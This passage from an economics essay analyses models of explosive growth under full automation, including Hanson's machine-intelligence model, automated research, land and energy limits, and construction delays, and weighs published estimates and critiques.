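If α is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. In the 2019 American figures used earlier, capital per worker was about $390,000, so a robot able to do any job would have been worth building for up to about $780,000. That assumes robots last as long as other capital. If they lost an extra 10% of their value each year, the limit would be about $380,000.

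Now suppose such a robot costs $5 million and its price never changes. Nobody would build one today, but if capital per worker and wages grow by 2% a year, building one starts to pay after about 93 years. A robot ten times as expensive would start to pay 115 years later. As long as wages keep growing, a robot with any finite cost eventually becomes worth building.

After that point, investors divide capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return, and the production function simplifies to

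Y = A · (θ^(1−α) · K + θ^(−α) · L) · (1 − α)^(1−α) · α^α

When machines and workers are perfect substitutes at the margin, capital no longer runs into diminishing returns. The same progress in technology (A) that used to produce steady growth then makes growth accelerate.

The change is very gradual, however. If people save enough to support 2% growth beforehand and 5% of capital wears out each year, these equations give growth of about 3% fifty years after the first robot pays for itself, just under 6% after a century, and 30% only after about two hundred years. Labour still contributes two thirds of output when the first robot appears, and its contribution takes a long time to become negligible. Rising wages can therefore explain why full automation would happen eventually, but a rapid takeoff needs robots that become much cheaper or more capable, which means a rising θ. Trammell and Korinek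 likewise attribute expectations of full automation soon to rapid gains in what machines can do for their cost.

Two hundred years is also a long time for A to keep rising by itself. If progress needs a growing number of researchers and the population stops growing, wages might level off before robots become profitable.

A rising θ speeds up growth but can hurt workers. Once robots and people compete directly, accumulating capital no longer raises wages. Growth in A still does, but wages fall if α times the rate at which robots improve exceeds the growth rate of A. If α is one third and A grows by 1.3% a year, the rate that produces 2% wage growth before automation, wages fall once robots improve by more than about 4% a year. Trammell and Korinek expect it to be difficult to steer technology permanently so that growth stays moderate and labour keeps a substantial share of income.

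### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson put numbers on the effect of improving machines much earlier. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, combines full automation with computers that keep getting cheaper. His production function is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and L counts people together with machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose decreasing returns deliberately, to rule out accelerating growth and keep his estimates conservative.

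General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 35% a year compounded continuously. The steady growth rate is the combined contribution of these three sources, divided by one minus the exponents of the inputs that investment can multiply. While machine intelligence is too expensive to use, this gives

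(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Once machine intelligence is cheap enough to replace people, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. In this formula, automation ties labour's contribution to the rapid improvement of computers instead of slow population growth. It also lets investment increase the supply of labour, which more than halves the denominator.

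Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the result as growth on the order of the rate at which computing improves. The match is only approximate. If the exponents were 20% larger, output would double in less than six months. The result is also sensitive to the price of computers, as the formula shows when the other assumptions stay the same:

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before automation | Growth after automation |
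|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Hanson's assumption) | 4.3% | 45% |
| 3 years | 3.8% | 31% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Prices never fall | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If prices never fell and general technology also stopped improving, growth after automation would be zero. Each round of investment yields proportionally less than the one before, so accumulation alone cannot sustain growth the way it could with constant returns. Hanson acknowledges that growth theory often favours constant or increasing returns. With constant returns to these inputs, his steady path would disappear and growth would accelerate.

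Prices of AI hardware have also fallen much more slowly in recent years than he assumed, at least by the rough comparison of server prices in the previous section. Cheaper software could make up for this, because the model's outcome depends on the cost of getting the work done.

Some variations make less difference. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output grows about 31% a year, doubling every 27 months. Hanson also lets computers take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, and the transition can still be quick. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person is already growing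 by 22% a year.

Wages rise as long as computers mostly complement people. After full automation, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, about 29% a year, because nobody would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

Hanson defended such high growth rates by citing his 1998 projection from long-run economic history. Its median forecast was that the economy would shift to doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output shows no sign of this so far, but the forecast had wide uncertainty and did not come from the growth model, which gives no date for machine intelligence.

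Hanson also replaced the assumed rates of improvement with learning by doing, in which technology improves as producers gain experience. He set the strength of learning so that output still doubled every 16 years before automation. Reducing human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time to 13 months, compared with 14 years when the rates of improvement were fixed from outside the model. At 0.24, growth accelerated continually instead of settling at a steady rate. The exact figures are fragile, since he had to assume very strong learning in computers to match their falling prices.

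## Technology improved by automated research, with production also automated

In Hanson's version with learning by doing, production improved technology, and a small change in one exponent turned steady growth into accelerating growth. Automated research creates a similar feedback. If machines do both research and production, the economy can speed up technological progress by devoting more output to research, and faster progress yields more output for further research.

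### Two equations and a loop

The first equation describes production:

Y = A · K^α

K now stands for everything that investment can increase, including ordinary equipment, robots and digital workers. The capital exponent, α, is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1% and technology stays fixed. It is 1 if returns are constant, and below 1 if production also needs something that investment cannot increase, such as land.

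The second equation describes research:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. R is research spending, which we can take to be a fixed share of output, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, doubling R raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same research produces an eighth of the growth rate once technology has doubled.

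The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If an economy permanently does twice as much research as it otherwise would, its technology ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been.

The two equations form a feedback loop. If α is 0.9 and technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%. The economy can then afford 1% more machines, which raise output by another 0.9%. That pays for 0.9% more machines, and so on. The increases in output add up to 10%, so research spending also rises by 10%.

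If λ is 1, this makes progress about 10% faster. But technology is now 1% more advanced, so the next ideas are harder to find. If β is 3.1, that makes progress about 3.1% slower. On balance, progress is about 7% faster, so the next 1% improvement arrives sooner and growth accelerates.

For other values, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises research spending by 1/(1 − α)%. Progress speeds up by λ/(1 − α)% and slows down by β%, so growth accelerates if

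λ/(1 − α) > β

Dividing both sides by β and multiplying by 1 − α gives

r + α > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is below 1, growth fades.

### The same condition in different notation

This derivation assumes that the stock of machines catches up with output after each improvement. When growth accelerates, it never fully does. Erdil and Besiroglu prove the result without that assumption. They write the growth rate of output as the sum of a term for research and a term for capital accumulation. A weighted average of two positive numbers is always at least as large as their weighted geometric mean, and with suitable weights A cancels out of that mean. What remains is that the growth rate of output is at least proportional to Y^ε, where

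ε = (r + α − 1)/(1/β + α)

The excess exponent ε is positive whenever r + α is greater than 1. The growth rate then rises with a positive power of output, so growth is hyperbolic.

Trammell and Korinek reach the same condition by the shorter route, and refer to a separate proof by Trammell. The letters in the two papers have different meanings, which hides the agreement:

| | Here | Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix | Trammell and Korinek |
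|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of extra research | λ | λ | ξ |
| How fast ideas get harder to find | β | φ | β |
| Capital exponent | α | d | α |
| Condition for hyperbolic growth | r + α > 1 | λ/φ + d > 1 | ξ/(1 − α) > β |

In Trammell and Korinek's version, research depends on the stock of machines instead of on current spending. That delays the acceleration somewhat but does not change the condition.

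The result depends on technology multiplying the output of all other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider more general production functions, including the extreme case in which technology and machines are useful only in fixed proportions. With constant returns to machines, they can then guarantee hyperbolic growth only if r is above 0.5.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The usual estimate of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared productivity growth with the research effort behind it. Samuel Hammond quotes their main finding in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), which criticizes the case for explosive growth. In the United States as a whole, research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research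 effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5.3% a year, to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for r from the same paper, meaning that when research grows by 5.3% a year, technology improves by about 1.7% a year. This puts the threshold for α at 0.68. Because the estimate of r already includes the rate at which ideas have been getting harder to find, hyperbolic growth requires research effort to grow much faster than the number of human researchers can, but doesn't require ideas to become easier to find.

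The table shows what this means for economies that all start with output growing by 10% a year. It assumes that machines never wear out, that r is 0.32 and λ is 1, and that each economy has settled into its long-run pattern of growth.

| Capital exponent (α) | Growth after 30 years, technology fixed | Growth after 30 years, automated research | Years until output becomes infinite with automated research |
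|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 41 |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 22% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 15% | 93 |
| 0.7 | 4.4% | 10.6% | 510 |
| 0.6 | 3.3% | 7.9% | never |

If α is 0.9 and technology is fixed, growth takes 90 years to fall from 10% to 5%. With automated research, growth in the same economy passes 30% after 37 years. Improving technology can therefore make growth accelerate even when returns to machines are too weak to sustain it on their own.

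If α is 0.6, automated research cannot keep growth from slowing, because a 1% improvement in technology raises research spending by only 2.5%, less than the 3.1% needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But with automated research, growth takes 115 years to fall from 10% to 5%, compared with 15 years with fixed technology.

The decreasing returns in Hanson's model would not prevent acceleration if machines also did research. His combined exponent of 0.77 and an r of 0.32 would sum to 1.09.

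The value of r is uncertain, however. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. After correcting for this, they estimate r at about 0.6, which lowers the threshold for α to 0.4. The correction matters for machines because an economy can run many copies of its best AI researcher. Elsewhere in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu take values of 0.2 for both λ and β from two literature reviews. That makes r equal to 1, so any positive α would be enough.

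### How long the acceleration takes

If the growth rate is proportional to Y^ε and starts at g, output becomes infinite after

T = 1/(ε · g)

With α at 1, r at 0.32 and λ at 1, ε is about 0.24. An economy that starts with 10% growth then passes 30% growth after about 27 years, when output is about 93 times its initial level, and reaches infinite output after about 41 years. This path is nearly the same as that of the hyperbolic economy in the first section, which had an ε of 0.25. It illustrates how the model behaves and is not a forecast, because the model does not determine when full automation will begin.

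The same acceleration takes 206 years if growth starts at 2%, and 14 years if it starts at 30%. As with fixed technology, the starting rate depends largely on the price of the machines, the saving rate and how long the machines last. If robots and digital workers are expensive, an economy could satisfy r + α > 1 by a wide margin and still not reach explosive growth for a century.

The timing also depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio, so both exponents might be very high or very low. If r stays at 0.32 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, T rises from 41 to 51 years. The figures from the two reviews put both exponents at 0.2. This implies a much higher r, which makes acceleration more certain, but T rises to 60 years because extra research speeds up progress so little.

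### Four singularities

Automation can produce accelerating growth under several conditions, of which r + α > 1 is one. Aghion, Jones and Jones give four examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the first, machines do all the production and technology improves at a rate set outside the model, which produces the double-exponential growth described in the previous section. In the second, research is automated but people still do the production, and output becomes infinite in a finite time only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough.

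Aghion and colleagues' third example is the closest to the model here, but it doesn't need full automation. They use Cobb-Douglas functions for both production and research and interpret the exponent on machines in each as the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do half of the tasks in each activity, α is 0.5. They assume that ideas get harder to find at a rate of 0.5, which makes r equal to 1. The sum is then 1.5, and output becomes infinite in finite time even though people still do half of the tasks. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one, so the result stands.

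The example's assumption about research is optimistic, though. If r were 0.32 with all research automated, automating half of it would reduce r to 0.16. α would then have to exceed 0.84, so automating half of production would be far from enough. The result also requires an elasticity of substitution of at least one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, even a small set of tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth.

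The fourth example is an AI system that improves its own intelligence. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones, and assume that the system gets better at improving itself as its intelligence rises. If ideas for improving it do not run out too quickly, its intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

An explosion in intelligence alone need not have much effect on output, because production also requires physical tasks. A chemical plant with unlimited intelligence in its control room still needs pumps and pipes. Output becomes infinite only if the system can also improve physical technology without limit, for example by inventing much better pumps. Aghion and colleagues note that natural laws may cap physical productivity, in which case the explosion in intelligence would not cause an explosion in output.

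### When people were the accumulable input

According to Davidson, people were an accumulable input until about 1880. Trammell and Korinek note that the model also describes that situation if K stands for the number of people. In 1993, Michael Kremer used a model of this kind to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years.

Davidson used several growth models to examine whether growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell or because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. He concluded that growth would have kept accelerating, even with ideas harder to find, if population had kept rising with output. He also concluded that the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find.

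Kremer also tested the mechanism by comparing five regions that became isolated from one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations, a match that would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

But five regions are a small sample, and their land areas rank in the same order. Larger regions may have had other advantages. Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australia did not develop farming earlier.

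The other main evidence is the long-run record of world output. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to it in 2020. His model's median date for explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The record also gives a rough check on ε. Growth first exceeded 0.3% about 650 years before the fitted curve reaches infinity, so the formula for T gives an ε of about 0.5, twice the value in the illustration above.

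The model assumes that population still rises with output, so these dates are not forecasts. Models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2021, but the actual rate over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. Davidson adjusted the model to start from the actual rate, and this version reaches explosive growth about 40 years later.

The early data are also too poor to show whether growth accelerated gradually. Growth may have been slow and roughly constant until about 1500, then risen in a single transition that lasted until 1900. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a change of this kind around the Industrial Revolution. Growth in that period was also faster than Roodman's model predicts, which Davidson counts as evidence for a single large change. Davidson's analysis suggested that growth had accelerated before the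 Industrial Revolution, but a longer analysis by the researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion.

History therefore gives only modest support to the hyperbolic model, but it isn't strong evidence against accelerating growth either, since a world that has gone through one large change in its growth rate could go through another. The model has stronger support because it also fits modern data. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the recent past. Erdil and Besiroglu also find this family of models persuasive, but give some weight to theories in which institutions, such as property rights, matter more than the number of people having ideas.

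### Is the result a knife-edge?

In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond argues that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. He criticizes the AK model, in which α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Nobody can measure α precisely enough to know which would happen.

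This is a fair criticism of the claim that growth with fixed technology would stay constant forever. With automated research, though, the condition for hyperbolic growth is an inequality, which any α above 0.68 satisfies if r is 0.32. The constant returns suggested by the second-earth thought experiment are well within that range, and a land share of a few percent would not change this.

Constant exponential growth requires r + α to equal exactly 1. Davidson makes the same point about growth theory in general, citing a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of models can produce constant growth only under a knife-edge condition, although some theories avoid this by spreading research over an ever larger variety of products. Standard models explain today's steady growth by assuming that population grows at a constant rate, so they give no reason to expect steady growth once machines can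 multiply in place of people.

Being slightly above or below the threshold also makes little difference for a long time. With r at 0.32, an economy that starts with 10% growth is growing by 10.6% after 30 years if α is 0.70, and by 9.4% if α is 0.66. The first economy eventually reaches infinite output and the second does not, but the first needs about 340 years just to reach 30% growth. How far an economy is from the threshold therefore matters more than which side it is on. That weakens the knife-edge objection, but it means an economy can satisfy the condition without growing explosively in any practical sense.

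### Whether the returns to research will last

Hammond's second objection is that r will "trend towards zero absent a major technological breakthrough" rather than stay at 0.32. He compares AI workers with migrant workers in Qatar, whose labour is worth little to employers because the supply is almost unlimited. But his example shows diminishing returns to workers in production, which would lower α, not r.

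Better evidence comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In the American data, he finds only one change in this pattern over 130 years, around 1930. If technology continues to rise by equal amounts, its percentage growth rate will fall towards zero. Research effort has grown exponentially, so the ratio of technology's growth rate to that of research effort, which is how r is measured in the data, would also fall towards zero.

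There are also theoretical reasons why r might fall. Trammell and Korinek note that if the number of useful technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without limit, so that progress stops. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and say that better fishermen "would not change what is in the pond". But they also mention that research might be easier for AI than for people, because human researchers have to spend more and more time learning what others have discovered, and an AI system might be able to absorb far more of it.

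How much a fall in r would matter depends on α. If α is 1, any positive r keeps the growth rate rising. Even improvements of equal size each year would do so, since machines multiply at a rate proportional to A. If α is 0.95, r can fall to 0.05 before growth starts to fade, but if α is 0.75, growth starts to fade once r falls below 0.25. The objection is therefore serious mainly if production has strongly decreasing returns.

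A more general version of the objection is harder to answer. Hammond sees no good reason to assume that returns measured today will hold far outside the range of the data. In the illustration with T at 41 years, technology has tripled by the time growth reaches 30% a year. Technology would triple in about 65 years at the 1.7% a year implied by the estimates above, so this is not a huge extrapolation in how fast ideas get harder to find. But research spending is 93 times higher by then, and the calculation relies on research becoming 93 times as effective as a result. By the time growth reaches 100% a year, technology has risen tenfold and research spending more than 13,000-fold.

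The capital exponent requires even more extrapolation, because existing estimates of returns to scale come from economies in which people do most of the work, and nobody has observed one in which machines do all of it. The model is therefore more credible as an argument that growth could accelerate to 30% than as a description of what would happen afterwards. Hammond himself expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but in a series of temporary surges, and he finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

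### The odds that these authors give

In a June 2021 report, Davidson put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the probability that such AI would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his minimum of 10%. In an appendix, he gives his own estimate as about 30% by 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident in 2023. If AI that can do most or all tasks arrives this century, they consider explosive growth by 2100 "about as likely as not" (a probability between 33% and 66%). They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction also gives roughly even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century. This claim is stronger because it allows for the chance that such AI never arrives, and they say in a footnote that the paper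 does not argue for it.

Both sets of odds are judgements rather than direct results of the equations, and they also allow for obstacles outside the model, such as regulation and tasks that machines cannot do.

Other experts have been much more sceptical. Davidson describes a survey published in 2018 in which all the experts thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey gave them data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average.

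## Land, energy and other inputs that cannot be multiplied

A fully automated economy still needs some inputs that investment cannot produce, which economists call fixed factors. A company can build another robot factory, but it cannot create more land or sunlight. As machines multiply, each one has less land and energy to work with, so it adds less to output than the one before. Capital therefore has diminishing returns again, even though labour no longer limits production.

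Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, W, to the production function. When machines do all the work, output is

Y = A · K^α · W^(1−α)

where K is everything that investment can increase. In a competitive economy, the exponent 1 − α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed factor. The larger this share, the more the fixed factor slows growth.

### What natural resources earn today

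Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, add up the income from farmland, pasture, timber, minerals and fossil fuels. Since 1970, this total has generally been less than 5% of world income, and recently about 3%. The share has not trended upward, although the world's population doubled over that time. In farming societies, land alone earned more than 20% of income.

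These figures leave out urban land. Eden and Kuruc argue that people can make more of it by building, and that its value comes from the buildings and the people nearby. This argument is less convincing for sites whose location matters, such as a plot next to a port. The 5% that Trammell and Korinek assume leaves a small margin for such sites.

### Growth with a small fixed factor

With fixed technology, growth fades when a factor such as land cannot be multiplied, but it fades slowly if that factor's share of income is small. Suppose the share is 5%, and new machines at first add 35% a year to the stock while 5% of the stock wears out, so the number of machines grows by 30% a year. A thousand times as many machines then produce about 700 times as much output. At that point, new machines add 25% a year, and the stock grows by about 20%. The stock's growth rate takes 28 years to fall to that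 level and another 72 to fall to 10%. Output grows 0.95 times as fast as the stock throughout.

The table shows the growth rate of the machine stock for different shares. The last row uses two thirds, which is roughly labour's share when people do the work.

| Fixed factor's share | Growth after a tenfold rise in machines | Growth after a thousandfold rise | Rise in machines at which growth stops |
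|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 23% | more than 10^28-fold |
| 5% | 26% | 20% | 8 × 10^16-fold |
| 20% | 17% | 4% | 17,000-fold |
| 67% | 2.5% | never gets there | 19-fold |

The enormous numbers in the last column follow from the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that enough machines can make up for any shortage of land. That assumption cannot hold on such a scale, so the numbers are not predictions.

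If technology improves at a rate set outside the model, growth does not fade to zero. In the long run, machines and output grow at the same rate, g. The production function then gives g = g_A + αg, where g_A is the rate of technological progress, so

g = g_A/(1 − α)

Long-run growth is the rate of progress divided by the fixed factor's share. If that share is 5%, progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. When people do the work and their number is constant, labor is the fixed factor and its share is two thirds, so the same progress produces growth of only 1.5%. The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, which is equivalent to having a fixed factor with a share of 23%. Progress of 1% therefore produced growth of only 4.3% when computer prices never fell.

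Without a fixed factor, the same progress would make growth accelerate forever. Trammell and Korinek call the difference a technicality when the fixed factor's share is small, because the long-run growth rate is then so high. But the long-run rate here, 20%, is below the threshold for explosive growth, and reaching that threshold would require progress of 1.5% a year. The economy also approaches its long-run rate slowly. If 5% of machines wear out each year, a machine stock that starts out growing by 5% a year takes 65 years to reach 10% growth and 143 years to reach 15%. A stock that starts out growing by 30% a year is still growing by 25% after 43 years.

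Growth can still be hyperbolic with automated research, because a fixed factor with a 5% share leaves r + α well above 1 at the usual estimate of r. Under the earlier assumptions about automated research, an economy that starts with 10% growth passes 30% after about 31 years, compared with 27 years without a fixed factor. Growth can also accelerate when machines do only part of the research. In a Cobb-Douglas research function with an r of 0.32, they need to account for about 16% of the research input.

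A fixed factor makes more difference to wages, because machines then also compete with people for land. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology makes every input more productive at the same rate, wages stagnate in the long run. If technology improves only the machines, whether wages rise depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, according to Trammell and Korinek. With a land share of 5%, wages rise if that elasticity is below 20 and fall if it is above 20.

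### When machines cannot make up for scarce resources

More machines may not compensate for a shortage of energy, since a data centre without electricity produces nothing. If resources and machines are gross complements, resources eventually limit output however many machines there are.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and resources earn 5% of income at first. If K and W both start at 1, output is

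Y = 1/(0.95/K + 0.05/W)

With fixed technology, output cannot rise more than 20-fold. If the stock of machines starts growing by 30% a year, as in the earlier example, it rises tenfold in nine years. By then, output has risen about sevenfold and resources earn 34% of income. Depreciation stops growth when output reaches about 17 times its initial level.

This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, not only on the 5% of income that resources earn today. Output could rise 160,000-fold if the elasticity were 0.8, but less than threefold if it were 0.25.

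Technology that saves resources can raise the ceiling on output. Trammell and Korinek use Z for resource-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as having more land or energy. For example, a new lamp might give the same light with half the electricity. Once resources are the bottleneck, output is roughly proportional to Z × W, where W is the fixed supply of resources. Output can then grow only as fast as Z improves, and better robots alone don't raise it.

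Energy statistics give a rough idea of how fast Z improves now. The energy used per unit of world output fell by nearly 2% in 2025, after falling by about 1.3% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. If energy were the bottleneck and the 2025 rate continued, a fully automated economy would grow by about 2% a year, no faster than rich countries have grown since 1900. The figures measure technology imperfectly, though, because they also reflect the weather and changes in what countries produce.

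Automated research could improve Z faster, but returns to research would have to be much higher to keep growth from slowing. Since output now rises only in proportion to Z, r would have to be at least 1. Suppose r is 0.32 and λ is 1. When output doubles, research spending also doubles, but further improvements become almost nine times as hard to find. Growth therefore falls by 77% with each doubling of output, even though machines do all the production and research. Growth of 20% would fall to less than 5% after one doubling and to about 1% after two. However, the 0.32 estimate is for technology as a whole, and resource-saving research may have higher or lower returns.

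Growth could still accelerate at first. As long as resources earn only 5% of income, the economy behaves almost as if α were 0.95. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth starts to slow only once the resource share has risen enough to reverse the condition for acceleration. If r is 0.32, that happens at a share of 32%. By then, in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, machines have multiplied about ninefold. Output has risen more than sixfold, or further if technology has also made resources more productive.

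Trammell and Korinek expect this period of acceleration to be substantial. Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure, and say it might be short and end before growth reaches 30%. A sixfold rise takes about seven years at 30% growth, so if the elasticity were this low, an economy that started slowly could easily reach the resource limit before growing that fast.

The studies that Trammell and Korinek cite often find that the elasticity is well below one over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. When energy prices rise, a factory cannot replace its furnaces immediately, but it can choose more efficient ones when it does replace them.

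Eden and Kuruc's data seem to point to an elasticity of substitution near one between natural resources and other inputs. Since 1970, labour and capital have grown faster than the use of farmland, timber, fresh water, wild fish and fossil fuels. If these resources were strong complements to labour and capital, and technology improved the use of all inputs equally, the resources' share of income should have risen, but it did not. Trammell and Korinek suggest instead that resource-saving technology kept the share low. The two explanations fit the past equally well, but only the second implies that resources would limit growth if machines multiplied faster than resource-saving technology improved.

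A steady share over fifty years is also weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many machines. Eden and Kuruc designed their method for modest changes in population, and they warn that complementarity might begin to matter at populations much larger than today's.

### Sunlight, land and metals

Both reviews argue that physical limits are far away, but they give different figures for energy. Trammell and Korinek write that people use less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in one passage that energy use could grow 1,000-fold. In another, they estimate that energy use is 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which would leave room for a 10,000-fold rise.

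Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's figure for world energy use in 2025 as 655 exajoules, an average of about 21 terawatts. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives the Energy Institute's total as above 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,361 watts per square metre, so Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts, of which roughly half reaches the surface.

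| Calculation | Energy use (terawatts) | Sunlight (terawatts) | Sunlight divided by energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, lower ratio | 40 | 44,000 | 1,100 |
| 2025 energy use, sunlight at the surface | 21 | 87,000 | 4,200 |
| 2025 energy use, sunlight above the atmosphere | 21 | 174,000 | 8,400 |

Trammell and Korinek's ratio is about right for the surface, although energy use has grown since the 2013 source they cite. Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.01% is close to the ratio above the atmosphere. Their lower ratio of sunlight to energy use is too pessimistic because it assumes nearly twice the actual energy use and counts only about a quarter of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

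Even the correct ratio would not allow explosive growth for long. If energy use rose in step with output at 30% a year, after 32 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. The practical limit would come sooner. Solar panels covering all the world's land and converting a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 240 times today's energy use, which the economy would reach after 21 years. Cutting energy use per unit of output by 2% a year would delay this by less than two years. Nuclear power could add to the supply, but growth at this speed could continue for many decades only if resource-saving technology improved far faster than it does now.

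The result for land is similar. Erdil and Besiroglu count about 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land out of 100 million habitable, so the built-up area could expand about 67-fold. If each unit of output needed as much built-up land as today, 30% annual growth would use up the habitable land in 16 years. Building taller or putting factories in deserts would extend that period, and keeping farms and forests would shorten it.

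Metals look less restrictive. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare-earth metals used in electronics are present in low concentrations throughout Earth's crust, so producers can obtain more of them if they have enough energy for mining and refining. The limits on computation are even looser. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical limits would allow Earth to run about 10^17 digital workers, roughly ten million times the current human population.

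Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for output to rise at least a hundredfold, which they say would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is growth of only 26% a year. The transition would have to take less than 18 years to keep growth above 30% throughout.

They also use history to estimate the risk of a bottleneck. Growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since farming began, and slow population growth was the one major new bottleneck to appear in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates another tenfold. A single past case is weak evidence, and they settle on a lower figure after looking at specific resources. They consider it "unlikely" (defined as a probability between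 10% and 33%) that inputs of this kind would prevent explosive growth.

### Delays in building

Power stations can be scarce even when sunlight is plentiful. World energy use grew by only 1.3% in 2025 and electricity use by about 3%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) forecasts growth in electricity use of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Solar generation grew by almost 30% in 2025, but it supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity. In a fully automated economy, the whole energy system might have to grow by almost 30% a year.

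Erdil and Besiroglu examine construction delays by adding one equation to the model with fixed technology:

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

Savings are sY, and I is the investment that actually adds to the capital stock. The larger η is, the faster investment catches up with savings. The average delay is 1/η years. If growth would be sA without delays, the long-run rate g now satisfies

g + g²/η = sA

so the loss is larger the faster the economy grows. The table applies this to an economy that would grow by 30% if it saved 20% of output and had no delays.

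| Average delay | Growth with 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| 3 months | 28% | 22% |
| 1 year | 24% | 26% |
| 3 years | 19% | 38% |
| 5 years | 16% | 50% |
| 10 years | 13% | 80% |

The average wait in *AI industrial takeoff* is roughly three months. Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are more likely, but they set them aside because the saving rate and the productivity of machines are more uncertain. That is reasonable for judging whether growth would be much faster than today. It is less convincing for the 30% threshold, since a three-year delay would require the economy to save almost twice as much.

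Improving technology can overcome the delays, but the delays weaken its effect on growth. With a five-year delay, doubling A raises growth from 16% to 26%, compared with 30% to 60% without delays. If A improved by 2% a year, the economy with the five-year delay would take about 46 years to reach 30% growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent for rapid investment. Its growth stayed near 10% a year for a long period and once reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require only twice that peak, and AI could help to plan and build the new capacity. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy their machines and copy their technology. The world as a whole has no richer economy to buy from or copy, so it would have to make all the new equipment itself.

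## Tasks that machines cannot yet do

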